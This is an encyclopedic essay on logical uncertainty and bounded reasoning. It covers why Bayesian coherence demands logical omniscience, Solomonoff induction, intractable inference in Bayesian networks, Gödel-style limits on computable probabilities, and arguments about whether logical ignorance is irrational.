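# Logical uncertainty and trust in predictors: why a bounded reasoner cannot hold all consequences of its hypotheses in mind

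## Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about what follows from them

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. A person may know the rules of chess but not whether White can force a win from some position, or may have the full text of a computer program but not know what it will print. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have worked on the subject since at least the middle of the twentieth century, because the standard mathematical account of rational belief, Bayesian probability theory, does not allow for it. The theory assumes that a reasoner who is unsure what the world is like still knows everything that a given description of the world implies, which actual reasoners do not.

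*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference between uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about what follows from them with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows which program the computer runs may still be unable to predict its output. The observer may not know the input, because it depends on an unseen coin toss, or may not have worked out what the program does. For example, the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which few people know offhand.

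Uncertainty about the coin is empirical because someone has to look at the coin to resolve it. Uncertainty about the digit is logical, since a person with enough paper could calculate the answer without observing anything new. Most practical questions involve both kinds. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will stand is unsure how hard the wind will blow and what the equations give for a wind of that strength.

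Some apparent cases of logical uncertainty are really about words. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz mentions someone who can't say whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces because they don't know what "dodecahedron" means. In a harder case, a weak chess player makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mate step by step, and none of the steps would be new to the player. The player had all the information needed to see the mate but had not put it together. Schwarz concludes that the problem is access to information rather than ignorance.

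Working out what follows from facts takes time, memory and computing power. Every person and every machine is a *bounded reasoner*, meaning one that has limited amounts of these and so has considered only some hypotheses and some of their consequences at any moment.

### Updating on evidence

A *hypothesis*, in the Bayesian sense, is a claim about how some part of the world works that is definite enough to give probabilities to observations. The *prior* is the probability a reasoner gives the hypothesis before some piece of evidence comes in. The *likelihood*, written P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true. *Conditioning* is the step from the prior to a new probability, the posterior, by Bayes's rule:

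P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a box prints a 0 or a 1 whenever someone presses its button. One hypothesis is that the box tosses a fair coin each time; another is that it always prints 1. A reasoner gives them priors of 0.8 and 0.2, presses the button three times, and gets three 1s.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three 1s | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
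| Fair coin | 0.8 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Always 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2/3 |

The products add up to 0.3, which is P(E), and dividing each product by 0.3 gives the last column.

The same calculation can be described another way. Before anyone presses the button, the reasoner has a probability for every combination of hypothesis and printout. Three presses have eight possible printouts, so there are sixteen combinations. The reasoner divides the coin hypothesis's 0.8 evenly, giving 0.1 to each printout, and puts all of the other hypothesis's 0.2 on three 1s. These probabilities form a *joint distribution*, which covers every combination of answers to all the questions under consideration. Conditioning means crossing out the combinations that disagree with what happened and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1. The joint distribution therefore determines in advance how the reasoner will respond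 to any possible evidence, and learning only selects among those responses.

This works smoothly because anyone can see what the two hypotheses imply. Now suppose the rival to the coin hypothesis is that the box runs through the digits of pi from the 87,653rd onwards, printing 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one. The prior is again 0.2, and the box again prints three 1s. If the three digits are all odd, the likelihood is 1 and the posterior is 2/3, as before. If any of them is even, the likelihood and the posterior are both 0. A reasoner who knows exactly what the hypothesis and the evidence are, but hasn't computed those digits, can't tell which posterior is correct. Treating the digits like coin tosses would give a likelihood of 1/8 and leave the hypothesis at 0.2. That is a sensible stopgap, but the posterior that the hypothesis and the evidence determine is either 2/3 or 0.

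Calculating a likelihood assumes that the reasoner knows what the hypothesis implies. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, presents this as the easiest way to see how much Bayesian theory assumes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies the point about likelihoods to science. Someone could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, but be able to work out only very roughly what follows. They would then not know how much credit those laws deserve for any particular observation.

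Scientists regularly face uncertainty about what follows from a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard pattern of confirmation, in which a scientist deduces an empirical consequence from a hypothesis, runs the experiment, and becomes more confident in the hypothesis if the consequence is observed. Einstein published such a prediction, that gravity bends starlight, in 1911, and astronomers observed the effect during the solar eclipse of May 1919. Bayes's rule describes how that observation should have changed people's confidence in the theory, but it has no step for deducing the prediction. It treats P(E | H) as available from the start, as if anyone who could state the theory already knew its consequences.

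### The digit-of-pi argument

Probabilities are *coherent* when they obey all the laws of probability, which include giving probability 1 to every logical truth. *Logical omniscience* means being certain of every logical truth, and so knowing every consequence of one's beliefs. A short argument, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, shows how much coherence requires. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7.

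1. Arithmetic alone then proves that the digit is a 7, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2".
2. Whenever A implies B, a coherent reasoner gives B at least as much probability as A.

A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument shows that the probability of a 7 must be 0. A person who says "about 10%" has broken the laws of probability, whatever the digit is.

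And yet 10% seems exactly right. There are ten possible digits, none of them is known to turn up more often than the others in pi, and a person without a computer has no quick way of finding this one. Garrabrant and colleagues state the general principle: where a reasoner knows nothing that bears on a logical claim, its probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true. They find the idea in work by the statistician Leonard Savage from 1967. Anyone who felt almost certain that the digit in position 10^100 was a 9, and had no reason for it, would rightly arouse suspicion. (A laptop can produce the 87,653rd digit in moments, but the one in position 10^100 is out of practical reach.)

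LessWrong also gives an argument that such intermediate probabilities lead to absurdity. Suppose a bettor assigns probability 0.5 to the claim that some far-off digit of pi is odd. Either "odd" or "even" is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical claim implies anything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. A bet on the digit therefore seems to be worth at least half a billion dollars.

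The argument is flawed because the bettor gives 0.5 to "odd" and 0.5 to "even", but not to the contradiction "the digit has whichever parity it lacks". To get the billion dollars from "odd", the bettor would first need a proof that the digit is even, and nobody has done that calculation. The argument does show that a reasoner with intermediate probabilities can't also draw every consequence without doing any computation.

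One repair is to require the inequality in step 2 only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues credit versions of this idea to the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967 and the computer scientist Paul Christiano in 2014. This permits an answer of 10%, but it doesn't explain why 10% is better than 60%, as we would want a theory of reasoning about unproved claims to do.

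### Solomonoff induction

Bayes's rule does not specify where the hypotheses and their priors come from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer so general that it has become the fullest picture of an *ideal Bayesian*, a reasoner that gives every hypothesis a probability, knows everything each one implies, and changes its beliefs only by conditioning on evidence. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present the proposal as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations and William of Ockham's preference for simple theories.

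The task is to predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and almost any other prediction problem can be encoded as one of this kind. The hypotheses are all the *computable* ones, those for which some program always finishes and computes the probabilities the hypothesis gives. The priors come from treating the program fed to a general-purpose computer as a series of coin tosses. A particular program of L binary digits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so each extra digit halves its weight, and hypotheses that need long programs start with very little. The coin tosses also produce programs that stall partway through, and the technical versions of the theory have to allow for them. The reasoner runs all the hypotheses at once and averages their forecasts according to their current weights. After each symbol, Bayes's rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that symbol a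 higher probability.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains how this limits how much worse the reasoner can predict than any one of its hypotheses. Each forecast receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The penalty is one bit for a forecast of 1/2, two bits for a forecast of 1/4, and zero for a correct forecast made with certainty. If a hypothesis has starting weight w, the reasoner's total penalty never exceeds that hypothesis's total by more than −log₂ w, on any sequence.

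The reasoner's probability for the whole sequence is a sum over all hypotheses, and one term is w times this hypothesis's probability for the sequence. Since no term is negative, the sum is at least as large as that term, and taking logarithms gives the bound. For a hypothesis with a twenty-digit program, the gap is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of each hypothesis's probability as how much the reasoner trusts it. The bound then means that if any computable expert is consistently better than the rest, the reasoner will come to follow it, and will lose only a fixed amount while learning to do so.

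It is open to dispute how much simplicity contributes to this guarantee. Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee needs only that every hypothesis start with some positive weight, and that it is unclear what Ockham's preference for simplicity adds. Which programs count as short also depends on the choice of programming language. But the guarantee does require that the good hypothesis be on the list from the beginning, and that the predictor know at each step exactly what that hypothesis predicts. An ideal Bayesian never thinks of a new hypothesis or discovers a consequence. No program can carry out the full procedure, so no scientist or machine could use Solomonoff's prior to make predictions, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out.

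### Inside view and outside view

People with limited time often rely on forecasts without working anything out. *Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes how he and Amos Tversky came to name two ways of forecasting. In the 1970s Kahneman led a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the textbook would still take, and the answers clustered around two years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

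In a later talk, *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) described the distinction as one between an *inside view* and an *outside view*. Someone taking the inside view estimates what will happen from the particulars of the problem, while someone taking the outside view treats the problem as one instance of a class and looks at the statistics of that class. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios. Kahneman considers the outside view generally the better guide, though he calls its accuracy in his own case a fluke and admits that choosing the right class can be difficult. Fox, who had the figures in his head all along and still wrote down two years, was in much the same position as Schwarz's chess player.

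According to the forum LessWrong, the terms "inside view" and "outside view" have since spread beyond project planning. They also apply to forecasts made by other people and by machines. An inside view of a prediction is an account of how it comes about, from which one could derive the prediction. Someone taking an outside view has no such account and judges the prediction by its source's record or by similar cases.

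Usually both the inside view and the outside view are available to some degree. But suppose that a predictor, which might be a person, an instrument or a program, has made thousands of forecasts on all sorts of subjects, that every one has come true, and that nobody has any idea how it makes them. The outside view is then about as favourable as it could be, and there is no inside view. An ideal Bayesian would at least have started with weighted hypotheses under which the forecasts match the events, but a bounded reasoner may have none in mind. Can such a reasoner be right to trust the predictor anyway, and what, if anything, would it still lack if it did?

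## Why no finite reasoner can work out everything its hypotheses imply

A bounded reasoner that meets such a predictor can fall short of an ideal Bayesian in three ways. It may never have thought of the hypothesis. It may have thought of it but not worked out what follows from it. Or it may know how its beliefs bear on one another but lack the memory to list all the connections. More time and memory would help with all three, but no computer program can do everything an ideal Bayesian does.

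### Missing hypotheses, missing consequences and unlisted connections

Bayes's rule moves probability among the hypotheses a reasoner already has, and it can't add a new one. Suppose the reasoner with the push-button box, whose only hypotheses were "fair coin" and "always 1", sees the box print 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The first 0 rules out "always 1", so "fair coin" gets probability 1 and keeps it, even if the box keeps alternating for a year. The reasoner applied the rule correctly, but "the box alternates" wasn't one of its hypotheses.

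Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, says that real agents normally work with simplified models of a larger world that they can't write out in full. *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents* starts from the observation that nothing guarantees that the theories such an agent considers include the true one. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, argues that only a logically omniscient reasoner could follow regularity, the rule of giving some probability to every hypothesis that doesn't contradict itself. Philosophers sometimes recommend this rule as a form of open-mindedness, and it would be an obvious safeguard against omitting the true theory. Part of the difficulty in following it is that a hypothesis may contain a hidden contradiction, and there is no limit to how much work finding it can take.

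Not knowing what a hypothesis implies is a different problem from not having thought of the hypothesis. A reasoner who suspects that the box is printing the parity of the digits of pi has the right kind of hypothesis and lacks only its likelihood. This reasoner knows which calculation to do, while someone who hasn't thought of the hypothesis doesn't know that there is anything to calculate.

Unlisted connections between claims get less attention, but they are central to a post by the blogger nostalgebraist (2017). *bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* criticises the view that Bayesian methods are the single correct way to do science and inductive reasoning. One example, borrowed from another blogger, concerns the claims that California will be a US state in 2100 and that the US will exist in 2100. The first claim implies the second, so a coherent reasoner must consider the second at least as probable.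 But a person who considers each claim on its own may well call both 98% likely, which leaves no chance that the US survives without California. They might even give the California claim a higher probability, which is incoherent.

Anyone who understands the two claims would agree at once, without deriving anything, that California can't be a state of a country that has ceased to exist. According to nostalgebraist, people lack a map of all the claims they might consider and the logical connections between them. There are far too many claims for anyone to draw one. Instead, people have something more like a sense of plausibility, which they apply to whatever claim is in front of them.

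A commenter proposed treating the connection as a piece of evidence. Start with 98% for each claim, assume that they are independent, and fill in the joint distribution:

| | The US exists in 2100 | The US does not exist in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| California is a US state | 96.04% | 1.96% |
| California is not a US state | 1.96% | 0.04% |

The top right-hand entry is impossible, so we cross it out and scale up the rest. California's chance of surviving becomes 97.96% and the US's becomes 99.96%. These probabilities are coherent, and the US is now rightly more likely to survive than California. But merely considering California has cut the chance that the US disappears from 2% to 0.04%, a factor of about fifty.

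Nostalgebraist tried the same method on longer chains of claims, in which each implies the next and all start at 70%. The last claim rises to 95% in a chain of three, 99% in a chain of five, and 99.988% in a chain of ten, even though no evidence about the world comes in. The commenter answered that a reasoner should allow for the possibility that someone is picking the connections to mislead. That would help against an opponent, but a person can arrive at such a chain just by following a train of thought. The starting table is also odd, because to fill in the top right-hand entry honestly, a person has to ask whether it could happen, and then sees that it couldn't.

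One commenter under nostalgebraist's post objected that the "strong Bayesianism" it criticized was a straw man. The commenter quoted an imaginary conversation between a Toolbox thinker, who picks statistical methods to suit the problem, and a Lawful thinker, who treats the laws of probability as a standard for judging methods that needn't be a method themselves. A reply in the same discussion compared these laws to a theorem about machines with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever finish. Such a machine could decide what is provable in arithmetic. The theorem is true and useful to logicians, even though nobody can build the machine.

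Nostalgebraist didn't dispute the theorem, but objected that a result about reasoners who have the whole map can't guide a reasoner who doesn't, since that reasoner can't simply get the map. Drawing even part of it takes time, so the reasoner must also decide whether drawing it is worth the time. The defender of the standard agreed that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of knowledge, but considered it useful partly as a diagnostic, because an incoherence is a sign that some thinking is worth doing.

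If a person gives California 98% and the US 97%, the laws of probability show that the two numbers are inconsistent. They don't settle which number to change, by how much, or whether working that out is worth the time. Philosophers disagree about whether falling short of these laws makes a person irrational, but how far everyone must fall short is a mathematical question.

### The cost of a joint distribution

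Suppose a doctor wants to keep track of 50 yes-or-no propositions about a patient: a few diseases, some risk factors and a few dozen symptoms. Each proposition doubles the number of entries in the joint distribution, so the full table has 2^50 entries, or about 10^15. At eight bytes per entry, it would take up nine million gigabytes. With 300 propositions, the table would have about 2 × 10^90 entries, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

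People usually store probabilities in a Bayesian network instead, a diagram with arrows to each proposition from those it directly depends on. Fever, for example, may depend directly on three infections and on nothing else once these are known. The table for fever then needs eight numbers, one for each combination of infections present or absent. If none of the 50 propositions depends directly on more than three others, 400 numbers are enough to determine all 2^50 entries.

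The network makes the distribution small enough to store, but a doctor also has to compute answers from it, such as the probability of a disease given the symptoms, and this can be very hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many puzzles and scheduling problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

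The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 20 is on". The question is whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. In the network, each switch is a fair coin toss, and each condition is a proposition that depends on its three switches. A chain of further propositions has the form "all the conditions so far hold", and each depends only on the one before it and on the next condition. Every probability table in this network is tiny. The probability of the last proposition in the chain is the fraction of settings that solve the puzzle, so it is above zero exactly when a solution exists. Anyone who could quickly compute probabilities in every network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this type, and these puzzles are known to be as hard as any problem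 with quickly checkable solutions.

Estimating probabilities by simulation works well when there is no evidence to take into account. A computer can simulate the network about 20,000 times and count how often a proposition comes out true. The resulting estimate is very likely to be within one percentage point of the true probability, however large the network is. But when the reasoner wants a probability given some evidence, it can use only the simulated patients who match that evidence. If the evidence is a rare combination of symptoms, almost no simulated patients will have it.

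Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that this weakness extends beyond simulation to any method that guarantees an error below 1/2, which is barely better than answering "50%" every time. Someone with a fast method of this kind could return to the switch puzzle and ask for the probability that switch 1 is on, given that all the conditions hold. If the answer is 1/2 or more, the true probability is above zero, so if the puzzle has a solution, it has one with switch 1 on. If the answer is below 1/2, the true probability is below 1, so likewise any solvable puzzle has a solution with switch 1 off. They could fix switch 1 accordingly, then do the same for each remaining switch in turn. Checking the final setting would show whether the puzzle has a solution.

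Results of this kind are about methods that must work on every network. Many networks are easy, such as those where no two propositions are linked by more than one path, and a doctor may never meet a hard one. A computer that ran for long enough could solve even a hard network by going through all 2^50 combinations.

### No program can tell the provable from the refutable

In arithmetic, running a program for longer is not always enough. Given a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, such as Peano's, a sentence is a theorem if the axioms prove it and refutable if they prove its negation. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some sentences are neither. A coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. No program can meet even the far weaker requirement of giving every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence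 a probability below 1/2, even if it can give the remaining sentences any probabilities at all.

1. Suppose that a program A does this. Given any sentence, A always finishes and returns a fraction.
2. Gödel showed how to write sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves. Use this technique to write a sentence G that amounts to "A returns 1/2 or less when given G".
3. Run A on G, and wait for it to finish.
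4. If A returns 1/2 or less, then G is true. The axioms are strong enough to verify the result of any finished computation, so a record of the run supplies a proof of G. That makes G a theorem, and A should have returned more than 1/2.
5. If A returns more than 1/2, then G is false, and the record of the run supplies a refutation. A should have returned less than 1/2.

Either way A fails on G, so there is no such program. Relaxing the laws of probability won't help, because the argument doesn't use them.

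Anyone who runs A finds out whether G is true, and could add the right answer to A as a special case. But the same recipe then produces a new sentence on which the amended program fails. No single program can be right about all theorems and refutable sentences, though for any finite list of them there is a program with the right answers written into it. The proof therefore doesn't put any particular digit of pi out of reach.

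The proof assumes that A returns exact fractions, so it doesn't cover a program that only supplies better and better approximations to its probabilities. Such a program can search through all possible proofs in order and assign 1/2 + 2^(−n) to a sentence it proves at step n, 1/2 − 2^(−n) to one it refutes at step n, and exactly 1/2 to one it never settles. All theorems are then above 1/2 and all refutable sentences below. But a user has to wait for about n steps of the search to tell 1/2 + 2^(−n) from 1/2, so the probabilities are no more help than the search itself. If theorems have to be above 2/3 and refutable sentences below 1/3, the original proof applies again, because a rough approximation is enough to tell theorems from refutable sentences.

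The same trick of building something around the program's own answers also rules out a complete list of hypotheses. Take any program that forecasts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and construct a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the program gives the lower probability (or 1, if they are equal). The program loses at least one bit on every symbol, under the same penalty used for Solomonoff's reasoner. Yet the sequence can be computed by running the program and applying this rule, so the program has left out a computable hypothesis that predicts the sequence perfectly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempts at a mathematical theory of induction.

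Putnam wanted such a theory to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a reasoner could access. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine how badly these two aims conflict. They begin with a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including those that cannot be proved from the axioms. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities. If one did, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

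Gaifman and Snir recognized this problem and proposed counting a probability assignment as definable if a formula defines its values on simple empirical sentences, since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so this restriction gives up the rich language. They prefer to require certainty only about what is provable. A formula can then define the probabilities, but still no program can compute them.

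### Guesses that never become final

Some probability assignments can be defined but not computed, and a program may still be able to approximate them. The program prints a provisional probability for a sentence, then revises it after more computation. If the probabilities converge for every sentence, the program has approximated the assignment, although it may never be able to determine that a given probability is final. Garrabrant and colleagues list this convergence among the properties that any good method of handling logical uncertainty should have. They also want the probabilities to be coherent in the limit.

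Some mathematical claims say that every number passes a certain test, where the test finishes for each number. An example is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Logicians call these Π1 sentences. If such a claim is true, it seems reasonable to expect that a reasoner who keeps checking cases and never finds a failure will approach certainty that it is true. Π2 sentences, the next step up in complexity, say that for every number there is another that passes some test with it. An example is that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. Checking cases can't refute a claim like that, because the pair might always be further on.

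According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013 that if a computable reasoner approaches certainty about the Π1 truths and satisfies some plausible coherence conditions, it must end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

A self-referring sentence shows why. Let Q be a program that keeps revising its probabilities for sentences. Suppose these probabilities converge, are coherent in the limit, and approach 1 for every true Π1 sentence. Let S be the Π2 sentence "after every stage there is a later stage at which Q gives S a probability below 1/1000".

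Suppose S is false. Then from some stage k onwards, Q always gives S a probability of at least 1/1000, so that probability converges to at least 1/1000. But "from stage k onwards, Q always gives S at least 1/1000" is then a true Π1 sentence, so its probability approaches 1. This sentence contradicts S, so coherence pushes the probability of S to 0. The probability of S can't converge both to 0 and to at least 1/1000, so S must be true. Q's probability for S therefore drops below 1/1000 infinitely often, and since it converges, Q ends up giving a true sentence a probability of at most 1/1000. The same argument works with one in a billion in place of 1/1000.

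*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter and others, 2012) proposes probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition, which makes the probability of "every number passes" equal to the limit of the probability that the first n numbers pass, as n grows. A reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and meets this condition is certain of all the Π1 truths, and then of all the Π2 truths. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, Sawin and Demski's result implies that no program can approximate such an assignment even in the limit. Garrabrant's group gave up the condition to keep computability. Their logical inductors are coherent in the limit but never become certain of a sentence that has no proof, even a true Π1 sentence whose every instance is true when checked. A little permanent doubt about unprovable generalisations seems a smaller loss than computability.

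### What a computable Bayesian can still do

These impossibility proofs all concern a reasoner with opinions about the whole of arithmetic. Many people who use Bayesian methods only want to learn from coin tosses or measurements, and for them it makes sense to ask how much of the theory a program can carry out. Lopez-Wild (2026) proposes to study this question in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. A computable Bayesian has probabilities that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. Most probability distributions used in ordinary statistics are computable in this sense.

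Lopez-Wild's main theorem bears on an old dispute about infinity. Everybody agrees that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities if A and B exclude each other. Standard probability theory extends this to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events, a rule called countable additivity. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected the extension because it rules out a fair lottery on all the whole numbers. The probabilities in such a lottery should sum to 1, but they sum to infinity if every number has the same positive probability, and to 0 if every number has probability 0. De Finetti saw no reason why a person shouldn't believe in such a lottery, with probability 0 for each number and 1 for all of them together.

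Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute beliefs of this kind, because a computable probability measure has to be countably additive. In de Finetti's lottery every finite set of numbers has probability 0. Suppose a program has to estimate the probability of a set from a series of facts such as "the set includes 7" or "the set lies inside this other set". If the set contains all the numbers, its probability is 1, and the program might receive the facts that it includes 1, then 2, then 3. At some point, say after m facts, the program must give an estimate near 1. But the next fact could have been that the set lies inside the numbers from 1 to m + 1. The set would then have been finite, with probability 0, and the program's estimate would already have been wrong.

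How much this proves depends on how the program receives its sets. Lopez-Wild calls this the "obvious choice point" in the proof and defends the method used as the standard one. A reasoner who considered only finite sets and sets with finitely many numbers missing could label each set by kind and compute de Finetti's probabilities from the labels. But this reasoner would assign no probability to the set of even numbers, which is of neither kind. The theorem therefore has most force for reasoners who consider many kinds of events, which are the reasoners de Finetti had in mind.

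Conditioning, the other half of Bayesian theory, is not always computable. Lopez-Wild cites a 2019 proof by Ackerman, Freer and Roy that a reasoner may start with computable beliefs and learn something, and then no program can compute the beliefs it should now hold.

When a program can condition on its observations, a classical theorem by the mathematician Paul Lévy implies that, as a Bayesian, it assigns probability 1 to its estimate of a quantity approaching the true value as observations come in. Critics such as the philosopher Gordon Belot reply that we learn little from this about which sequences of observations are the exceptions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, identify the exceptions for computable Bayesians. For a broad class of quantities, the estimates all converge to the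 truth exactly when the sequence of observations is algorithmically random, which means roughly that no computable test shows it to be atypical of what the reasoner expects. For someone who expects a fair coin, 0, 1, 0, 1 repeated forever is not random in this sense, and neither is a sequence with a 0 in every thousandth place.

A reasoner can know that an estimate will converge without knowing how many observations that will take. Huttegger and colleagues show that for some random sequences, a program can work out how many observations are enough for any given accuracy. But for a wider class of quantities, they construct settings in which every sequence that guarantees convergence has some quantity for which no program can do this. A program that could do so would also solve the halting problem.

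In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando use these theorems to answer sceptics who doubt that convergence results matter philosophically. This is a good answer to the charge that the exceptions are arbitrary, but it helps less when a reasoner has the wrong hypotheses, because "random" here means random by that reasoner's own probabilities. The reasoner who was certain of a fair coin and met an alternating box is one of the exceptions, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

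*Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (2025), by the same three authors, deals with estimating an unknown parameter such as the bias of a coin. Under certain conditions, a computable Bayesian's beliefs converge on the true value if that value is random relative to the prior. If the prior is uniform over all biases, a bias of exactly 1/2 is not random, because a short program can single it out. The general guarantee therefore doesn't cover 1/2, though in a problem this simple the beliefs converge on it anyway for other reasons.

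Computable Bayesians are still free of several limits faced by a doctor who has to decide by tomorrow. Lopez-Wild deliberately leaves out limits on time and memory, and errors due to noise, so that the results apply to every reasoner no more powerful than a computer program. A calculation counts as feasible if it ever ends, so the table with 2^50 entries is no obstacle, and neither are the networks that Cooper, Dagum and Luby proved hard. Like an ideal Bayesian, a computable one also starts with a probability for every event it will ever consider, so it never has to deal with a hypothesis it hadn't thought of.

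## Is it irrational not to know what follows from one's beliefs?

Ignorance of logic may still be irrational even though nobody can be logically omniscient, just as an unfair verdict is a fault even though no judge is perfectly fair. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) describes a view popular among Bayesians that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. Its supporters can appeal to two well-known arguments that anyone who breaks the laws of probability could have done better whatever the world is like.

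### A certain loss and a needless error

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, tests these arguments with the example of a first-year logic student who has just learned to draw up truth tables. The student must work out whether Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a tautology, a formula that is true whether its parts are true or false. In elementary logic, "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If p is true, Peirce's law is true, because a formula that ends in "→ p" cannot then be false. If p is false, then p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false and the whole formula is again true. Peirce's law is therefore a tautology, but few people see this at a glance. It seems quite reasonable for the student to start out 70% sure of it and to grow more confident with each finished row of the table.

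According to the *Dutch book argument*, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the student is irrational.

1. A person who is 70% sure of a claim should regard 70 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. The student should therefore be willing to sell such a bet on Peirce's law for 70 cents.
3. Peirce's law is true in every possible case. The student takes in 70 cents, pays out $1, and is certain to lose 30 cents.
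4. It is irrational to accept a deal if refusing it would be better in every possible case.

Many people criticize step 1 because a person can be 70% sure of something without wanting to bet on it. The *accuracy argument*, which James Joyce published in 1998, doesn't rely on bets. In it, each probability gets a penalty for its distance from the truth, such as the square of the gap between the probability and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. The student's 70% gets a penalty of 0.09, while certainty would get none, so the student again has an alternative that is better in every possible case.

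Both arguments also apply to connections between claims. Someone who gives 98% to California being a US state in 2100 and 97% to the US existing then should be willing to buy a $1 bet on California for 98 cents and sell one on the US for 97 cents. The table shows the result of the two bets, the penalty for these probabilities, and the penalty for a coherent alternative of 97.5% for each claim.

| Case in 2100 | Result of the bets | Penalty for 98% and 97% | Penalty for 97.5% twice |
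|---|---|---|---|
| The US exists, with California | −$0.01 | 0.00130 | 0.00125 |
| The US exists, without California | −$1.01 | 0.96130 | 0.95125 |
| No US, and California is not a state of it | −$0.01 | 1.90130 | 1.90125 |
| No US, but California is a state of it | +$0.99 | 0.94130 | 0.95125 |

In the first three cases the person loses money and the coherent numbers are more accurate, but in the fourth the person makes 99 cents and the incoherent numbers are more accurate. Defenders of the two arguments exclude the fourth case because it is impossible, and their conclusion depends on excluding it.

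As Pettigrew explains, this holds in general. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids a guaranteed loss exactly when it is a weighted average of the truth values, 1 or 0, that the claims have in the cases on the list. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for a wide class of penalties, the same condition determines whether a set of probabilities avoids being less accurate than some alternative in every case. If the list contains exactly the logically possible cases, the condition is equivalent to coherence and therefore requires omniscience. Adding more cases to the list makes the condition weaker.

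### Cases that a person has not ruled out

By 1950 Good had observed that thinking can change a person's probabilities without any new evidence. In 1967 Savage complained that standard Bayesian theory ignores the effort such thinking takes. A person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published that year, takes up this complaint and proposes a longer list of cases.

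Pettigrew defends the proposal by asking what a reasonable list would be. If the list contained only the actual world, everyone who lost a bet would have been irrational to make it, which confuses the rational choice with the one that turns out best. A list of every way the world could really have been would also be too short. The civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so it could not have been true that Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and Ture wasn't. But someone who doesn't know about the name change can reasonably bet as if this were possible. Pettigrew thinks the same excuse covers a person who hasn't reasoned long enough to see that there must be infinitely many primes.

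On this view, the list should include every case that the person has not yet ruled out, whether by observation, by reasoning or in any other way. Hacking called these cases *personally possible*. If one option is worse than another in all of them, the person is in a position to see this, and choosing the worse option is irrational. Some personally possible cases are logically impossible, and philosophers disagree about what a logically impossible case could be. Pettigrew requires only that each case settle whether each claim the person has an opinion on is true or false.

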